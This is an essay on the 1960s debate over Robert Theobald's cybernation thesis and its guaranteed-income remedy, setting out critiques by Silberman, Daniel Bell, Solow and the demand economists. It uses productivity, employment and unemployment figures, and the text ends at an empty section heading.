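# The 1960s critics of Robert Theobald's cybernation thesis, from Charles Silberman to the demand economists

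## Theobald's claim that computers would end full employment

In 1963 and 1964 the economist Robert Theobald argued that computers, combined with automatic machinery, would destroy jobs in the United States faster than any economic growth could create them. He concluded from this claim, known as the cybernation thesis, that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked. Critics disputed the thesis for several years in magazines, lectures and books. Some were journalists who doubted that the machines had arrived, and others were economists who blamed unemployment on weak spending.

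Theobald (1929–1999), the India-born son of a British businessman, studied economics at Cambridge and later at Harvard, according to The Seattle Times' *Robert Theobald, 70, Futurist And Author* (1999). He dropped out of graduate school at Harvard and preferred the label "radical economist" to "futurist", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Robert Theobald*. By the early 1960s he was working in New York as a consulting economist. *The Nation* devoted its entire May 11, 1963 issue to his nine-chapter essay on abundance, which became the book *Free Men and Free Markets* later that year. He thought economics had developed as the study of how to share out scarce resources, but the American problem was now how to share out plenty.

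High unemployment made the subject urgent. The unemployment rate rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist, though the recession behind the rise had ended in February. In early 1964, three years into the recovery, the rate was still above 5%. *Time* magazine had already run an article called "The Automation Jobless", in which the deeper worry was that automation might stop the economy from creating enough new jobs. In the May 1961 speech proposing a moon landing, President Kennedy also asked Congress for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers. Retraining makes sense if workers can find jobs afterward, but Theobald thought a growing number of people would not.

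### Automation and cybernation

Michael (1962), not Theobald, coined the word "cybernation", to avoid repeating "automation" and "computers" in every sentence of *Cybernation*, a report to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a California think tank. Michael also suggested that the change might be great enough in degree to amount to a difference in kind.

Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, an article for the magazine *Liberation*, used "cybernation" more narrowly and based his case on how it differed from mechanization and automation. He did not define mechanization, the replacement of muscle by machines, and described it only as "the organizational process of the last one hundred and fifty years". His example of automation was an engine plant, where a block of metal goes into a row of machines and comes out as a finished engine block without anyone touching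 it. Such machinery was fast but could do only the job it was designed for, which limited how many people it could put out of work. Cybernation is the use of computers to control automated machinery. Because the computer makes decisions, the system can adapt, and a few people at the controls can run an operation that once needed a workforce.

Displacement is the loss of a particular job to a machine, whether or not the worker finds another. A machine line that makes engine blocks displaces engine workers, who can look for work elsewhere. Flexibility matters to the thesis because equipment that takes new instructions may be used to automate that work too. Michael described an early case, a $2,500 device called the TransfeRobot, which oiled clock bearings at one company and placed typewriter parts at another.

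### The five premises and the evidence for them

In March 1964 the thesis reached the White House. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group that included Theobald, sent President Johnson an open statement about three upheavals, in production, weaponry and human rights. Most of this Triple Revolution memorandum concerned the first. W. H. Ferry, an officer of the think tank that had published Michael's report, was the main organizer, and he drew heavily on Theobald's ideas. Laid out in order, the argument has five steps:

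1. Cybernation is a break with earlier technology.
2. Productivity growth is accelerating.
3. Machines are the underlying cause of current unemployment.
4. Demand cannot rise fast enough to employ everyone.
5. Income must therefore be separated from work.

To support its first premise, the committee argued that cybernation's principles of organization differed from those of industry as much as industry's had differed from farming's, and that cybernation was spreading far more quickly than either had. The closest it came to a measurement was a statement by Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, that the machines then in production had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. His department expected as many as 30% of students to leave school without one. But none of the memorandum's six numbered points of evidence gives a count of computers or computer-controlled factories,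 although anyone willing to visit the factories could test the premise.

Productivity is output per hour worked, so if it rises by 3.5% a year, output must rise as fast to keep total hours of work constant. If output stayed flat, employers would need about 16% fewer hours after five years. The committee reported that productivity had grown at an average rate above 3.5% in 1961, 1962 and 1963, well above the historical and postwar averages, and dated cybernation's "first visible upsurge" to 1960. It expected productivity to grow faster still because a durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the replaced worker's yearly wages. This premise is the most testable, but three years is a short period, and the economy was then recovering from a recession.

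On the third premise, the committee stated that the underlying cause of excessive unemployment was that the capability of machines was rising faster than many people's capacity to keep pace. This is a claim about structural unemployment, which persists because workers' skills or locations do not match the available jobs. The official unemployment rate had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s, and the committee thought this figure left out millions who had given up looking for work. The committee put the rate at about 15% for teenagers and about 30% for Black teenagers, and said that Black workers were unemployed at more than twice the white rate, regardless of occupation or education.

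Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the committee credited only about 200,000, less than 5%, to private industry "through its own efforts". Well over half of the 4.3 million were in the public sector, mostly in teaching. The memorandum does not explain how the 200,000 were separated from the rest, though the committee presumably excluded jobs that depended on government purchases. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show why private firms added so few jobs, since firms that cannot sell more goods stop hiring whether or not they use computers.

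The fourth premise has to rule out that explanation, or at least its usual cure, which is to raise aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services in an economy. Theobald had already rejected this cure in his 1963 essay, quoted in The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*. Unemployment would rise, he argued, and "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result." The committee argued that because most people get their income from jobs, those who lose their jobs can buy only the minimum. The goods they would otherwise have bought go unmade, and other workers lose their jobs in turn. It estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising. It added that military and space budgets were already holding up demand, since they took 10% of national output and directly employed 6 to 8 million people. Johnson had begun to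 trim those budgets.

In the committee's account, the unemployed want to buy plenty but lack the money, so the premise does not depend on satiation, the point at which people no longer want to buy more. Theobald combined the two ideas in 1963, describing a society in which people with money had few unsatisfied needs while those with many needs had no money. If he was right, spending could rise a good deal once people with unmet needs had money, and the dispute with the economists was over whether tax cuts and public spending could achieve this, or only a new way of distributing income. Theobald also held a milder version of the premise, in which demand could rise far enough but only with inflation. Evelyn Peel of the Library of Congress, summarizing his position for Congress in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (1967), reported his belief that full employment was possible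 only by giving up monetary stability.

The fifth premise is really the conclusion. The committee asked for "an unqualified commitment" to give every individual and family an adequate income as a right, in place of the patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief.

### What Theobald wrote alone and what the committee signed

Twenty-six people signed the letter to Johnson, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, the poverty writer Michael Harrington and the student activist Tom Hayden. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal signed with a note that he was in broad agreement, "though not entirely so". A White House lawyer, Lee White, replied on April 6 that the president had already declared war on poverty and had asked Congress for a commission to study technological change.

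Theobald's *Liberation* article, which came out that August, repeats much of the memorandum's evidence on unemployment in nearly the same words, but the two texts differ on the pace of change. The committee wrote that "no responsible observer" would try to describe it exactly. Theobald, under his own name, repeated an estimate by unnamed "authorities" that conventional work might in future need as little as 10%, or even 2%, of the labor force. He added that a large proportion of those born in the 1950s and 1960s had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job. It is unfair to attribute these forecasts to the other signers, and the article does not show how the 2% figure was derived.

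They also differed over what to do in the meantime. The majority wanted a transitional program that would train 100,000 more teachers a year, build up to a million homes a year, and spend at least $2 billion a year on public works. At the committee's own rate of 150,000 to 200,000 jobs per billion dollars, $2 billion would have employed 300,000 to 400,000 people, at most a tenth of the 4 million officially unemployed. The committee conceded that it would be deceptive to promise full employment from such public investment. Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker, dissented in a footnote. They argued that machines would fill any new openings for conventional work, so job programs belonged to the economy that was passing away. The footnote shows how literally Theobald took premise 4, whereas a signer like Harrington could endorse the memorandum and still hope for many public jobs.

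Theobald again went further than the committee on income. The committee left the form of the right to an income to "appropriate legal and governmental institutions", but he wanted it in the Constitution, where no agency or court could suspend or limit it. He also proposed a salary for students, starting perhaps at fourteen. He welcomed the end of compulsory toil, comparing it to "the lifting of the curse of Adam".

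### The guaranteed income

Theobald's guaranteed income was a right to an adequate income, whether or not a person worked, for every citizen and for anyone who had lived in the country for five years. According to Peel, the proposed amounts were at first $1,000 a year for each adult and $600 for each child, and later $1,050 and $650, which gave a couple with two children $3,400. If the family earned less than that, the government would make up the difference and add a premium of 10% of its earnings. A family that earned $2,000 would receive $1,400 to reach $3,400, plus a $200 premium, and end with $3,600.

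The premium was deliberately small, leaving the family only ten cents better off for each dollar earned, the equivalent of a 90% tax. Peel explained that a strong incentive to work has little value in an economy where cybernation has left few jobs. Milton Friedman, a free-market economist, and James Tobin, a liberal one, had each proposed a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. Neither assumed that jobs would vanish, and their illustrative rates let a family keep much more of what it earned.

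| Plan, for a family of four | Income with no earnings | Income with $2,000 of earnings | Gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theobald | $3,400 | $3,600 | $200 |
| Friedman | $1,500 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Tobin (at $400 a person) | $1,600 | $2,933 | $1,333 |

Friedman wanted to help the poor with as little interference as possible in markets and private lives. Tobin thought that existing welfare missed many people in need and gave the wrong incentives to those it reached. In *The Psychological Aspects of the Guaranteed Income*, published in a volume Theobald edited, the psychologist Erich Fromm (1966) argued mainly that such an income might greatly enlarge individual freedom. None of these arguments involves computers. President Johnson's automation commission went further in 1966, when it denied that faster technical progress had caused the high unemployment but still recommended a minimum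 family income. Premise 5 can therefore be true even if the first four are false.

It can also fail even if the first four hold. The journalist Henry Hazlitt thought the forecast was an old fear that events had refuted many times, but in *Income Without Work* (1966), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, he granted it for the sake of argument. If the country could soon produce everything anyone wanted in half the working time, he asked, why should half the population work forty hours a week to keep the other half idle, when everybody could work mornings only? Theobald needs an answer, because a shortage of work does not by itself determine who should go without it. The economist Stephen Rousseas, in *New Radicalism* (1965), attacked the remedy from the left. He expected the payments to make spending grow faster than output, so that rising prices would make the poor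 "poor all over again", and would do so again after the government raised the guarantee.

Hazlitt's other complaint was about incentives. A father of two who earned $2,500 at a nasty job, and whom the government topped up to $3,130, would soon see that he could quit and receive the same $3,130. Theobald's premium would have left such a man only $250 better off for a year's work, in effect a 90% tax on his earnings, so it hardly met the objection. This would matter little if cybernation had already abolished the job, but it was a serious drawback if the work still needed doing. The rates Theobald chose therefore depended on his forecast, although the principle of a guaranteed income did not.

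## Silberman's case that automation had barely arrived

Charles Silberman, a journalist at the business magazine *Fortune*, thought that most of the machines Theobald feared did not exist yet. He opened "The Real News About Automation" (January 1965) by saying that automation's effect on American employment had been "wildly and irresponsibly exaggerated, principally by social scientists". The novelist Jack Ludwig later quoted the line in *Partisan Review* (1966). The management writer Peter Drucker made a similar argument in *The New York Times Magazine*, also in January 1965, and so did the economist George Terborgh in *The Automation Hysteria* (1966), a study for the Machinery and Allied Products Institute, an association of machinery makers.

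Alphonzo Bell, a California congressman who thought Silberman was probably right that no sudden wave of automation was coming, repeated two alarming estimates of job losses in a newspaper column. The American Foundation on Automation and Employment called automation a major factor in the loss of 40,000 jobs a week, and George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, put the loss to machines at 80,000. Ordinary productivity growth would produce the lower number with or without computers. If productivity grew by 3% a year and output stayed flat, a labor force of 70 million would lose roughly 2 million jobs a year, or 40,000 a week. Meany's number would require productivity to grow by about 6% a year, far above any rate that either side reported for the whole economy.

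### How many factories computers ran

The sociologist Daniel Bell repeated Silberman's main finding in "The Bogey of Automation", an essay in the August 1965 issue of The New York Review of Books. Silberman had written that, ten years after computers came into use, "no fully automated process exists for any major industry in the U ...", and he saw no prospect of one in the immediate future. In *The Myths of Automation*, Silberman (1966) extended the attack to Michael, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and the whole Triple Revolution committee. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that full automation would not reach any industry for a very long time. He also found that blue-collar workers were a rising share of the workforce, although others had projected a fall, and he blamed teenage unemployment on the large number of teenagers.

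Theobald's standard was lower than full automation, since his cybernated systems could still have a few people at the controls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966) contains figures that come close to a count of such systems. The United States had about 25,000 computers by mid-1965, mostly for work such as accounting, billing and inventory. Only about 400 helped control industrial processes such as oil refining and papermaking, and in nearly all of these the computer did the calculations while a human operator set the controls. Fewer than a dozen, including those still on trial, were closed-loop systems, in which the computer sets the controls itself. Of the roughly 2 million machine tools in metalworking firms, about 7,000 ran on coded instructions from punched cards or tape.

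So few machines cannot have put 4 million people out of work. But the Bureau's figures give Theobald some support on how quickly they were spreading. Forecasts for 1970 ranged from 1,500 to 4,000 process computers, and the upper figure would be a tenfold increase in five years.

Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the memorandum of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, preferred to count all computers. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, he reported that 20,000 were in use by 1963, and cited a Bureau estimate that technological advance had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. The number of computers does little to explain those losses, because most computers were in offices and tape-controlled machine tools had been on the market for only two years by 1959. Older kinds of machinery must have caused most of the losses.

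Employment by industry suggests the same thing. The first three industries here were among the six that had most of the country's computers, and the other three lost workers fastest among the declining industries in the Bureau's study.

| Industry | Jobs in 1957 | Jobs in 1964 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical machinery | 1,343,800 | 1,548,400 | +15.2% |
| Insurance | 813,600 | 895,200 | +10.0% |
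| Federal government | 2,217,000 | 2,348,000 | +5.9% |
| Oil refining | 153,900 | 113,900 | −26.0% |
| Railroads | 985,000 | 665,000 | −32.5% |
| Soft-coal mining | 229,800 | 136,000 | −40.8% |

Coal lost customers to oil and natural gas, and the mines that survived bought bigger digging machines. Oil refining is the best case for Theobald, since refineries were leading users of process computers and cut a quarter of their jobs. But the Bureau also credited refiners with process improvements unrelated to computers. The comparison is limited because insurers and federal agencies had more work to do each year, and without computers they might have hired many more people.

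Bell relied on an earlier edition of the Bureau's study, from 1964, which covered 36 industries with almost half of civilian employment. He reported that it found no likelihood of computerization over the next decade in sixteen of them and only office use in six more. Computers might control production in the other fourteen, but eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized.

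Michael objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that November. The people he had asked about the study told him it did not yield data of this kind, and he thought no conscientious report could rule computers out of an industry for ten years. Bell answered in the same issue that the study described the new machines likely to affect labor needs over that period, and that for sixteen industries it did not mention computers. This is a weaker claim than his first, because analysts who leave computers out of a chapter have not necessarily concluded that computers will never arrive.

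The 1966 edition supports Bell on the substance, at least for the short run. The Bureau expected little technological change in clothing, furniture and footwear, where styles changed often and many firms were too small to afford much machinery. It predicted that by 1970 employment would rise in 17 of the 40 industries it covered and would probably fall in 13. The 17 growing industries had about 77% of the workers covered. The Bureau also warned that the timing of many changes was hard to predict.

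### Three fast years of productivity growth

Silberman's count of machines does not show whether productivity growth was accelerating, since ordinary machines can also raise output per hour. Bell examined the premise that it was, and began by doubting that anyone could measure technological change directly. The money value of equipment is misleading, since a bulldozer's price may rise only because its makers face little competition. Others cited the transistor as evidence that the delay between an invention and its use was shrinking, but atomic power was barely competitive with coal after almost twenty years. Bell was left with output per hour, which he called a gross measure because it also rises when workers are better trained or work faster.

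The committee described an acceleration in productivity, and output per hour in the private economy did grow faster after the war, by 3% a year compared with an average of 2% from 1909 to 1947. Bell found the largest gains on farms, where productivity grew by 5.7% a year between 1947 and 1959, and he attributed this to surplus workers leaving the land for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing, where the new machines should have had the most effect, the postwar average was only 2.5%. Glaberman (1965), in *Be His Payment High or Low*, a Marxist account of Detroit's factories, also put manufacturing slightly below the national average. Its productivity was growing much more slowly than in the decade after World War I, when the assembly line spread.

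Bell's argument has a gap, because the committee dated the first upsurge of cybernation to 1960, and an average over the whole postwar period would hardly register such a late change. Harrington (1965), in *The Statues of Daedalus*, looked at the recent years separately and found growth of 3.1% a year for 1958 to 1963 and 3.6% for 1960 to 1963. Together, these figures imply growth of only about 2.4% a year between 1958 and 1960, so the case for acceleration depended on the last three years.

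Those years ran from a recession into a recovery. When sales fall, a firm usually keeps its managers, its maintenance crew and many of its experienced workers, so output drops faster than hours worked. When sales recover, the same people produce more, and output per hour jumps even if the firm has bought no new equipment. The Bureau therefore listed capacity use among the nontechnical influences on productivity.

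Even a small effect can be misleading. Suppose productivity normally grows by 2.5% a year and a slump pushes it 3% below trend. If it returns to trend over three years, it will grow by about 3.5% a year during the recovery, close to the rate that impressed the committee, and then by 2.5% again. A lasting acceleration would look the same for those three years, so nobody in 1964 could tell the two apart without waiting for more data.

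Bell and Michael both cited Solomon Fabricant, an economist whom Michael called the father of current productivity measures. Michael quoted his warning that the answer depends on which five-year period one picks. Bell quoted a different passage, in which Fabricant judged the productivity index probably the best measure available, though not a good one, and found "no acceleration, no revolutionary change". The two passages are consistent. The warning especially weakens the committee's case, which relied on a period even shorter than five years. It is a reason to treat the acceleration as unproven, but Bell went further and called it probably false.

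Leon Keyserling, formerly President Truman's chief economic adviser, wrote in to support Bell but disagreed with him about productivity. He thought the high rates of the most recent years were a better guide than the long averages and would probably persist or rise further. But he believed that enough spending could employ everyone, so one could accept the committee's view of productivity without accepting its conclusion about jobs.

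### Early effects and distant ones

Michael's best argument was that averages hide the early effects of a new technology. He borrowed a joke from Labor Secretary Wirtz about a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer, who is comfortable on average. If cybernation had reached only a few workplaces, he argued, crude national statistics would be unlikely to show it. Firms had needed ten years to learn how to fit computers to their work, and few used them well even now. As knowledge of how to use computers grew, more firms would adopt them, and their competitors would have to follow.

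This is a fair account of how technologies spread, and it explains how cybernation could be important without showing up in Bell's figures. But it also removes much of the committee's evidence. The memorandum used national unemployment and productivity figures to show that the upheaval had begun. If the early effects are too small to appear in national statistics, something else must have caused those numbers. Bell added that if, as Michael had written, no model could predict how fast an industry would cybernate, then Michael had no basis for his own predictions.

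Striking cases remained, and Harrington had several, including one in which ten men could now make as many engine blocks as 400 had made in 1954. Bell distrusted such cases and quoted an old Jewish saying, "For example is no proof." His counterexample was the federal government, which had used automation more than any industry. The Civil Service Commission surveyed ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees and found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years. The agencies moved 77% of those displaced to other jobs at the same level, and no more than 2%, or about 33 people, became unemployed.

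Michael had cited a Budget Bureau official, Harold Seidman, who predicted in 1963 that a large proportion of government employees would either compete for fewer jobs or have to change occupations repeatedly. The survey is strong evidence against this as a description of the near future. But its figures could not include people whom the agencies never needed to hire, and Bell conceded that industries such as banking would have fewer new jobs than before automation. Michael also protested that he had predicted only that cybernation would "disrupt" the labor market, by which he meant changes in the content and status of jobs as well as unemployment. That may well have been true, but it is a much milder claim than Theobald's.

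Michael also insisted that no serious student of the subject expected most of industry to be fully automated soon. But some people on his side had come close to predicting it, so the position Silberman attacked did have supporters. An article in the socialist magazine *Dissent* about Michael's own pamphlet predicted that "very soon" the question would be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all. Harrington wrote that almost totally cybernated production of goods and routine office services was "now probable", though he gave no date beyond the "not-too-distant future".

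*Dissent* also published the angriest reply to him. *Real News and Automated Villains* accused *Fortune*, *Look* and *The New York Times* of distorting the facts, misunderstanding the technology and holding an archaic view of economics. The writer also found it curious that all three had published reassuring articles within days of each other. Ludwig shared the suspicion and noted that dozens of such pieces had appeared soon after Johnson appointed his automation commission. Even if the timing was more than coincidence, it doesn't show how many automated factories there were.

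More usefully, Ludwig observed that the two sides were discussing different moments. One side warned of the dislocation that full automation could bring, and the other replied that limited automation had caused little so far. Nobody had calculated how many workers each further step would displace. His description fits Silberman well, but not Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science who attacked the "criers of alarm" in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*. According to Bell, Simon expected computers to become able to think but did not expect them to cause mass unemployment. On the other side, Mattick (1969), in *The Limits of the Mixed Economy*, agreed with Silberman that automation was "still in its infancy" and may not have caused existing unemployment. But as a Marxist, he expected capitalism to break down eventually as machines replaced labor.

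Silberman's evidence therefore refutes the thesis's claims about the present. Computers did not yet run American industry and could not have been the main reason millions were out of work in 1964. His finding that the blue-collar share was rising also contradicts the idea that factory labor was already disappearing, but less strongly, because factories tend to hire quickly in a recovery. A few years of that rise are as weak a basis for a forecast as the committee's three years of productivity growth.

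The absence of any fully automated industry matters less for the future. Michael pointed out that unemployment would become desperately serious long before industry was fully automated. If every factory managed with half its workers and sold no more than before, half the jobs would disappear without any process being fully automatic.

A long delay would only postpone the general thesis, but some of the forecasts had dates. James Robinson, a reporter for the *Detroit Free Press*, reminded readers that unemployment had been forecast to reach 10% in 1965. That August, Bell reported that it had dipped below 5%. Theobald had predicted that a large proportion of people born in the 1950s and 1960s would never hold an ordinary job, and the oldest of them were already in high school. If Silberman was right about the pace of automation, most of that generation would find work before machines could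 do it. Employers could also cut many jobs without dismissals by leaving posts empty as people retired, which Bell thought practical wherever unions bargained effectively.

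## The economists' case that weak demand caused unemployment

Most leading academic economists blamed weak spending, rather than computers, for putting 4 million Americans out of work. Bell's essay in The New York Review of Books listed Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow of MIT and James Tobin of Yale among them. The government's economists had taken this position before Theobald published his thesis. In 1961, according to Time's *The Economy*, President Kennedy's advisers blamed the weak labor market on "inadequate demand".

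### Displacement, mismatch and weak demand

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in October 1963, the Council of Economic Advisers distinguished structural unemployment from unemployment caused by weak demand, which occurs when total spending is too low to create enough jobs of any kind. The Council did not count "technological unemployment" as a separate kind, because a new machine can cause either. The machine makes some skills obsolete, which is a structural problem. It also raises the amount the economy can produce, and if spending does not rise to match, workers lose their jobs because demand is too weak.

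On these definitions, Theobald's third and fourth premises fit together badly. If unemployment is mostly structural, employers have vacancies they cannot fill, and the remedy is to train or move workers. If there would be too few jobs even for well-trained workers, demand is too weak, even if machines are the reason more demand is needed. Theobald expected a general shortage of jobs, so his diagnosis was closer to the demand economists' than the committee's language about skills suggests. He differed from them mainly because he thought no policy could raise demand fast enough.

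Displacement figures do not settle whether computers or weak demand caused unemployment. In the federal survey, at most about 33 of 1,325,000 employees had lost their jobs to computers, which Bell attributed to the government's rapid expansion. However, federal employment rose by only 5.9% between 1957 and 1964, so most of the expansion must have been in the amount of data to process. The survey also does not cover hiring, which Bell conceded would slow. If a bank needs fifty fewer new clerks, whether the people it would have hired stay unemployed depends on whether other employers are hiring.

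Yale Brozen, a business economist at the University of Chicago, said that automation caused "redeployment, not unemployment" in a May 1965 lecture, excerpted in Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*. He cited a Labor Department study of 17 offices that had installed computers, where employment rose by an average of 7% in four years, although it fell in four of the offices. Growing firms were probably the most likely to buy computers, so these offices may not be typical. His long-run figures are more persuasive. Between 1919 and 1962, the hours needed per unit of output fell by 67%, yet the number of jobs rose from 42 million to 68 million. Demand can therefore keep up with a tripling of productivity over four decades, although it fell behind for years during the 1930s.

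### How fast output had to grow

Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour. To hold unemployment steady, the growth rate of output must therefore roughly equal the growth rates of productivity and the labor force combined, less any fall in the hours each person works. Bell put productivity growth at 3% a year and expected the labor force of 70 million to grow by 1.5 million a year, or 2.1%. The two rates add up to 5.1%, but Bell gave the required growth as 4.5%, without saying who had estimated it or how.

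A lower productivity figure would close most of the gap. Bell elsewhere quoted Fabricant's long-term rate of 2.5%, which gives a total of 4.6%. The gap would also close if the average work week shrank by about a quarter of an hour each year. That is possible, because part-time work was spreading. In a November 1965 lecture, *The Problem of Unemployment*, Burns (1969) reported that part-time and intermittent workers had grown from 27% of people with work experience in 1950 to 31% in 1963.

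Bell's figures for 1957 to 1962 suggest that 4.5% was about right. The labor force grew by 800,000 a year and unemployment by 200,000, so employment grew by 600,000, or a little under 1%. Output grew by 3.1% a year, so output per worker, as opposed to output per hour, rose by about 2.2%. Adding 2.1% for the new entrants gives 4.3%.

By the same figures, the shortfall in growth was small. Fewer young people were entering the labor force in those years, so growth of about 3.4% a year would have kept unemployment from rising. The economy had grown 3.8% a year between 1947 and 1957. The growth needed was probably somewhat higher than 3.4%, since productivity also rises faster when sales are good, but slower growth can account for the extra million unemployed without any acceleration in technological change.

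The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution would have accepted this calculation. It estimated that output had to grow by $30 billion a year, about 5% of national output. The Council's figures support that estimate, since output rose from $556.8 billion to $588.5 billion in the year to the third quarter of 1963 and the unemployment rate did not change. The committee and the economists disagreed about why growth had been too slow and whether the government could speed it up.

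The Council thought weak demand was clearly the cause of unemployment. In the decade after World War II, families were catching up on purchases, the Korean War added orders, and business investment was 10% to 11% of output. After 1957 investment fell to about 9%, and even in 1963 factories ran at only 87% of capacity. Tax rates dating from wartime were so high that the government would have run a large surplus at full employment. The Council estimated that output needed to be $30 billion higher in both 1962 and 1963 for unemployment to average 4%. This one-time gap was separate from the $30 billion of yearly growth.

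Its remedy was an $11.1 billion tax cut, which it expected to work in stages:

1. Consumers would have about $10 billion more after tax and would spend some 93% of it, or just over $9 billion.
2. That spending would become other people's income, and they would spend most of it in turn. These rounds would roughly double the first increase, to more than $18 billion.
3. Better sales would lead businesses, home buyers and local governments to invest another $5 billion to $7 billion, which would double in the same way.

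The total comes to about $30 billion. If the forecast was correct, an ordinary tax bill could achieve what Theobald had said no conceivable growth could. But the Council overestimated the effect. Gardner Ackley, a Council member, spoke at the University of Michigan on *Automation and Unemployment* (1964) shortly after the memorandum appeared, and later became the Council's chairman. In January 1965 he conceded that the tax cut would not bring unemployment down to 4%, though he still thought further stimulus could.

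Bell had two other reasons to think that governments could create enough demand. Unemployment had been low during the Second World War and the Korean War, when employers redesigned jobs to suit the workers they could get. West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had also maintained full employment for the previous ten years without a war. The foreign comparison is weaker if those countries used much less automation, but it shows that a modern industrial economy did not need to have 5% of its workers unemployed.

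### Solow's test of the structural explanation

Solow had already considered what would happen if the prophets of a second industrial revolution were right. In his July 1962 *Technology Review* article "Problems That Don't Worry Me", partly reprinted in *52 Years Ago* (2014), he compared an obsolete skill to an investment that suddenly loses its value, and thought society should bear part of the loss through retraining or tax relief. But he called it a fallacy to think that people could be unable to find jobs while they still wanted goods enough to work for them. An unemployed man's wants alone do not bring employers any sales, so the argument also requires someone to keep spending high, and Solow did not think the adjustment would be automatic.

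Solow tested the structural explanation statistically in his 1964 Wicksell Lectures in Stockholm, published that year as *The nature and sources of unemployment in the United States*. If new machinery and declining industries were causing the unemployment, it should have become more concentrated in certain regions and among the unskilled. According to Bell, Solow found no increase in regional variation between 1950 and 1960. The shares of unemployment in different occupations and industries had not changed over ten years either. This is good evidence against a large structural shift, but people who stop looking for work are not counted in the figures, and the committee believed that millions had stopped looking.

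The Council ran a similar test. It used data from 1948 to 1957 to estimate how much each group's unemployment normally rose with total unemployment, then compared the expected rise from 1957 to 1962 with the actual rise. If machines were causing unusual unemployment, the groups most exposed to them should have had larger rises than expected.

| Group | Actual rise, in percentage points | Expected rise |
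|---|---|---|
| All goods-producing industries | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Mining, forestry and fisheries | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Construction | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| All blue-collar occupations | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Semi-skilled workers | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Unskilled laborers | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Manufacturing workers did better than expected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers were eliminating factory jobs. Miners and unskilled laborers did worse than expected, so some unemployment was structural.

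Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University and the leading structuralist, thought the test addressed a position nobody held. He complained in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979) that no structuralist had claimed that the trouble began suddenly in 1957 or that demand was adequate. He had supported the tax cut, and doubted only that it could bring unemployment down to 4% before employers ran short of skilled workers. He also distrusted the occupational categories, pointing out in his part of *Comments on "The Concept of Job Vacancies in a Dynamic Theory"* (1966) that nearly half of the semi-skilled "operatives" worked outside manufacturing, and that the professional class included both nuclear physicists and lion tamers.

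Killingsworth's evidence was that unemployment had risen among the less educated and fallen among the better educated since the war. The Council replied that any such shift had happened before 1957, when unemployment still fell to about 4% without serious skill shortages. Between 1957 and 1962, the unemployment rate for college graduates had more than doubled, from 0.6% to 1.4%, while the rate for men with eight years of school or less rose by about half. The Council had the better argument on whether lack of schooling would block a recovery.

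Burns, who had chaired the Council under President Eisenhower, pointed out that total unemployment was the same in 1950 and 1964, but the gaps between teenagers and adults, women and men, and nonwhite and white workers were all wider in 1964. This was harder for his successors to answer, because weak demand cannot easily explain a change between two years with the same unemployment rate. Burns agreed that weak demand had been a major cause of unemployment since 1957, but thought that other changes, most of which had little to do with computers, had made full employment harder to reach. These included the growing number of women, students and part-time workers.

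### Whether work could run out

In *Free Men and Free Markets*, Theobald cited farm surpluses and $60 billion of unused productive capacity as proof that abundance had arrived. Rousseas (1965), in his *Partisan Review* critique, thought this confused two meanings of scarcity. To an economist, a resource is scarce if using it for one thing means giving up another, and resources are scarce in this sense in rich societies as well as poor ones. He blamed the farm surpluses on the power of thinly populated states in the Senate. The idle capacity was a symptom of the slump, so Theobald was treating the demand economists' main evidence of weak spending as evidence of abundance.

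Rousseas also argued that public policy could achieve full employment at any rate of growth, even zero. That is possible, but with productivity rising at 3% a year, an economy with no growth would have to keep cutting hours, much as Hazlitt had suggested. Bell doubted that the country would have to choose this. He cited an estimate that meeting a presidential commission's modest goals for health, education, cities and transport would cost over $1,130 billion by 1975, about $150 billion more than the national output expected at 4% growth. The country therefore had plenty of useful work to do, but would still have to fund it.

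Herbert Simon, who expected computers to be able to think one day, had another reason to believe people would still have work, which economists call comparative advantage. Bell quoted Simon's example in a November 1965 reply in The New York Review of Books. Suppose a computer is 1,000 times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic, but only 100 times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then saves 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation, so if wages are similar, an employer will use the computer for bookkeeping first. Bookkeepers become a smaller share of the staff and stenographers a larger one, even though the computer is faster at both jobs.

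The example shows which jobs people will do. The number of jobs depends on demand, as Bell said, and the pay depends on the cost of computers. An employer will keep the stenographer only if 100 hours of her wages cost no more than one hour of the computer. If that hour costs $500, she can earn up to $5 an hour. If it falls to $100, she can earn at most $1, then below the legal minimum of $1.25. Simon's argument is therefore much more reassuring about whether people will have work than about their wages.

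### Keyserling and Brozen on the remedy

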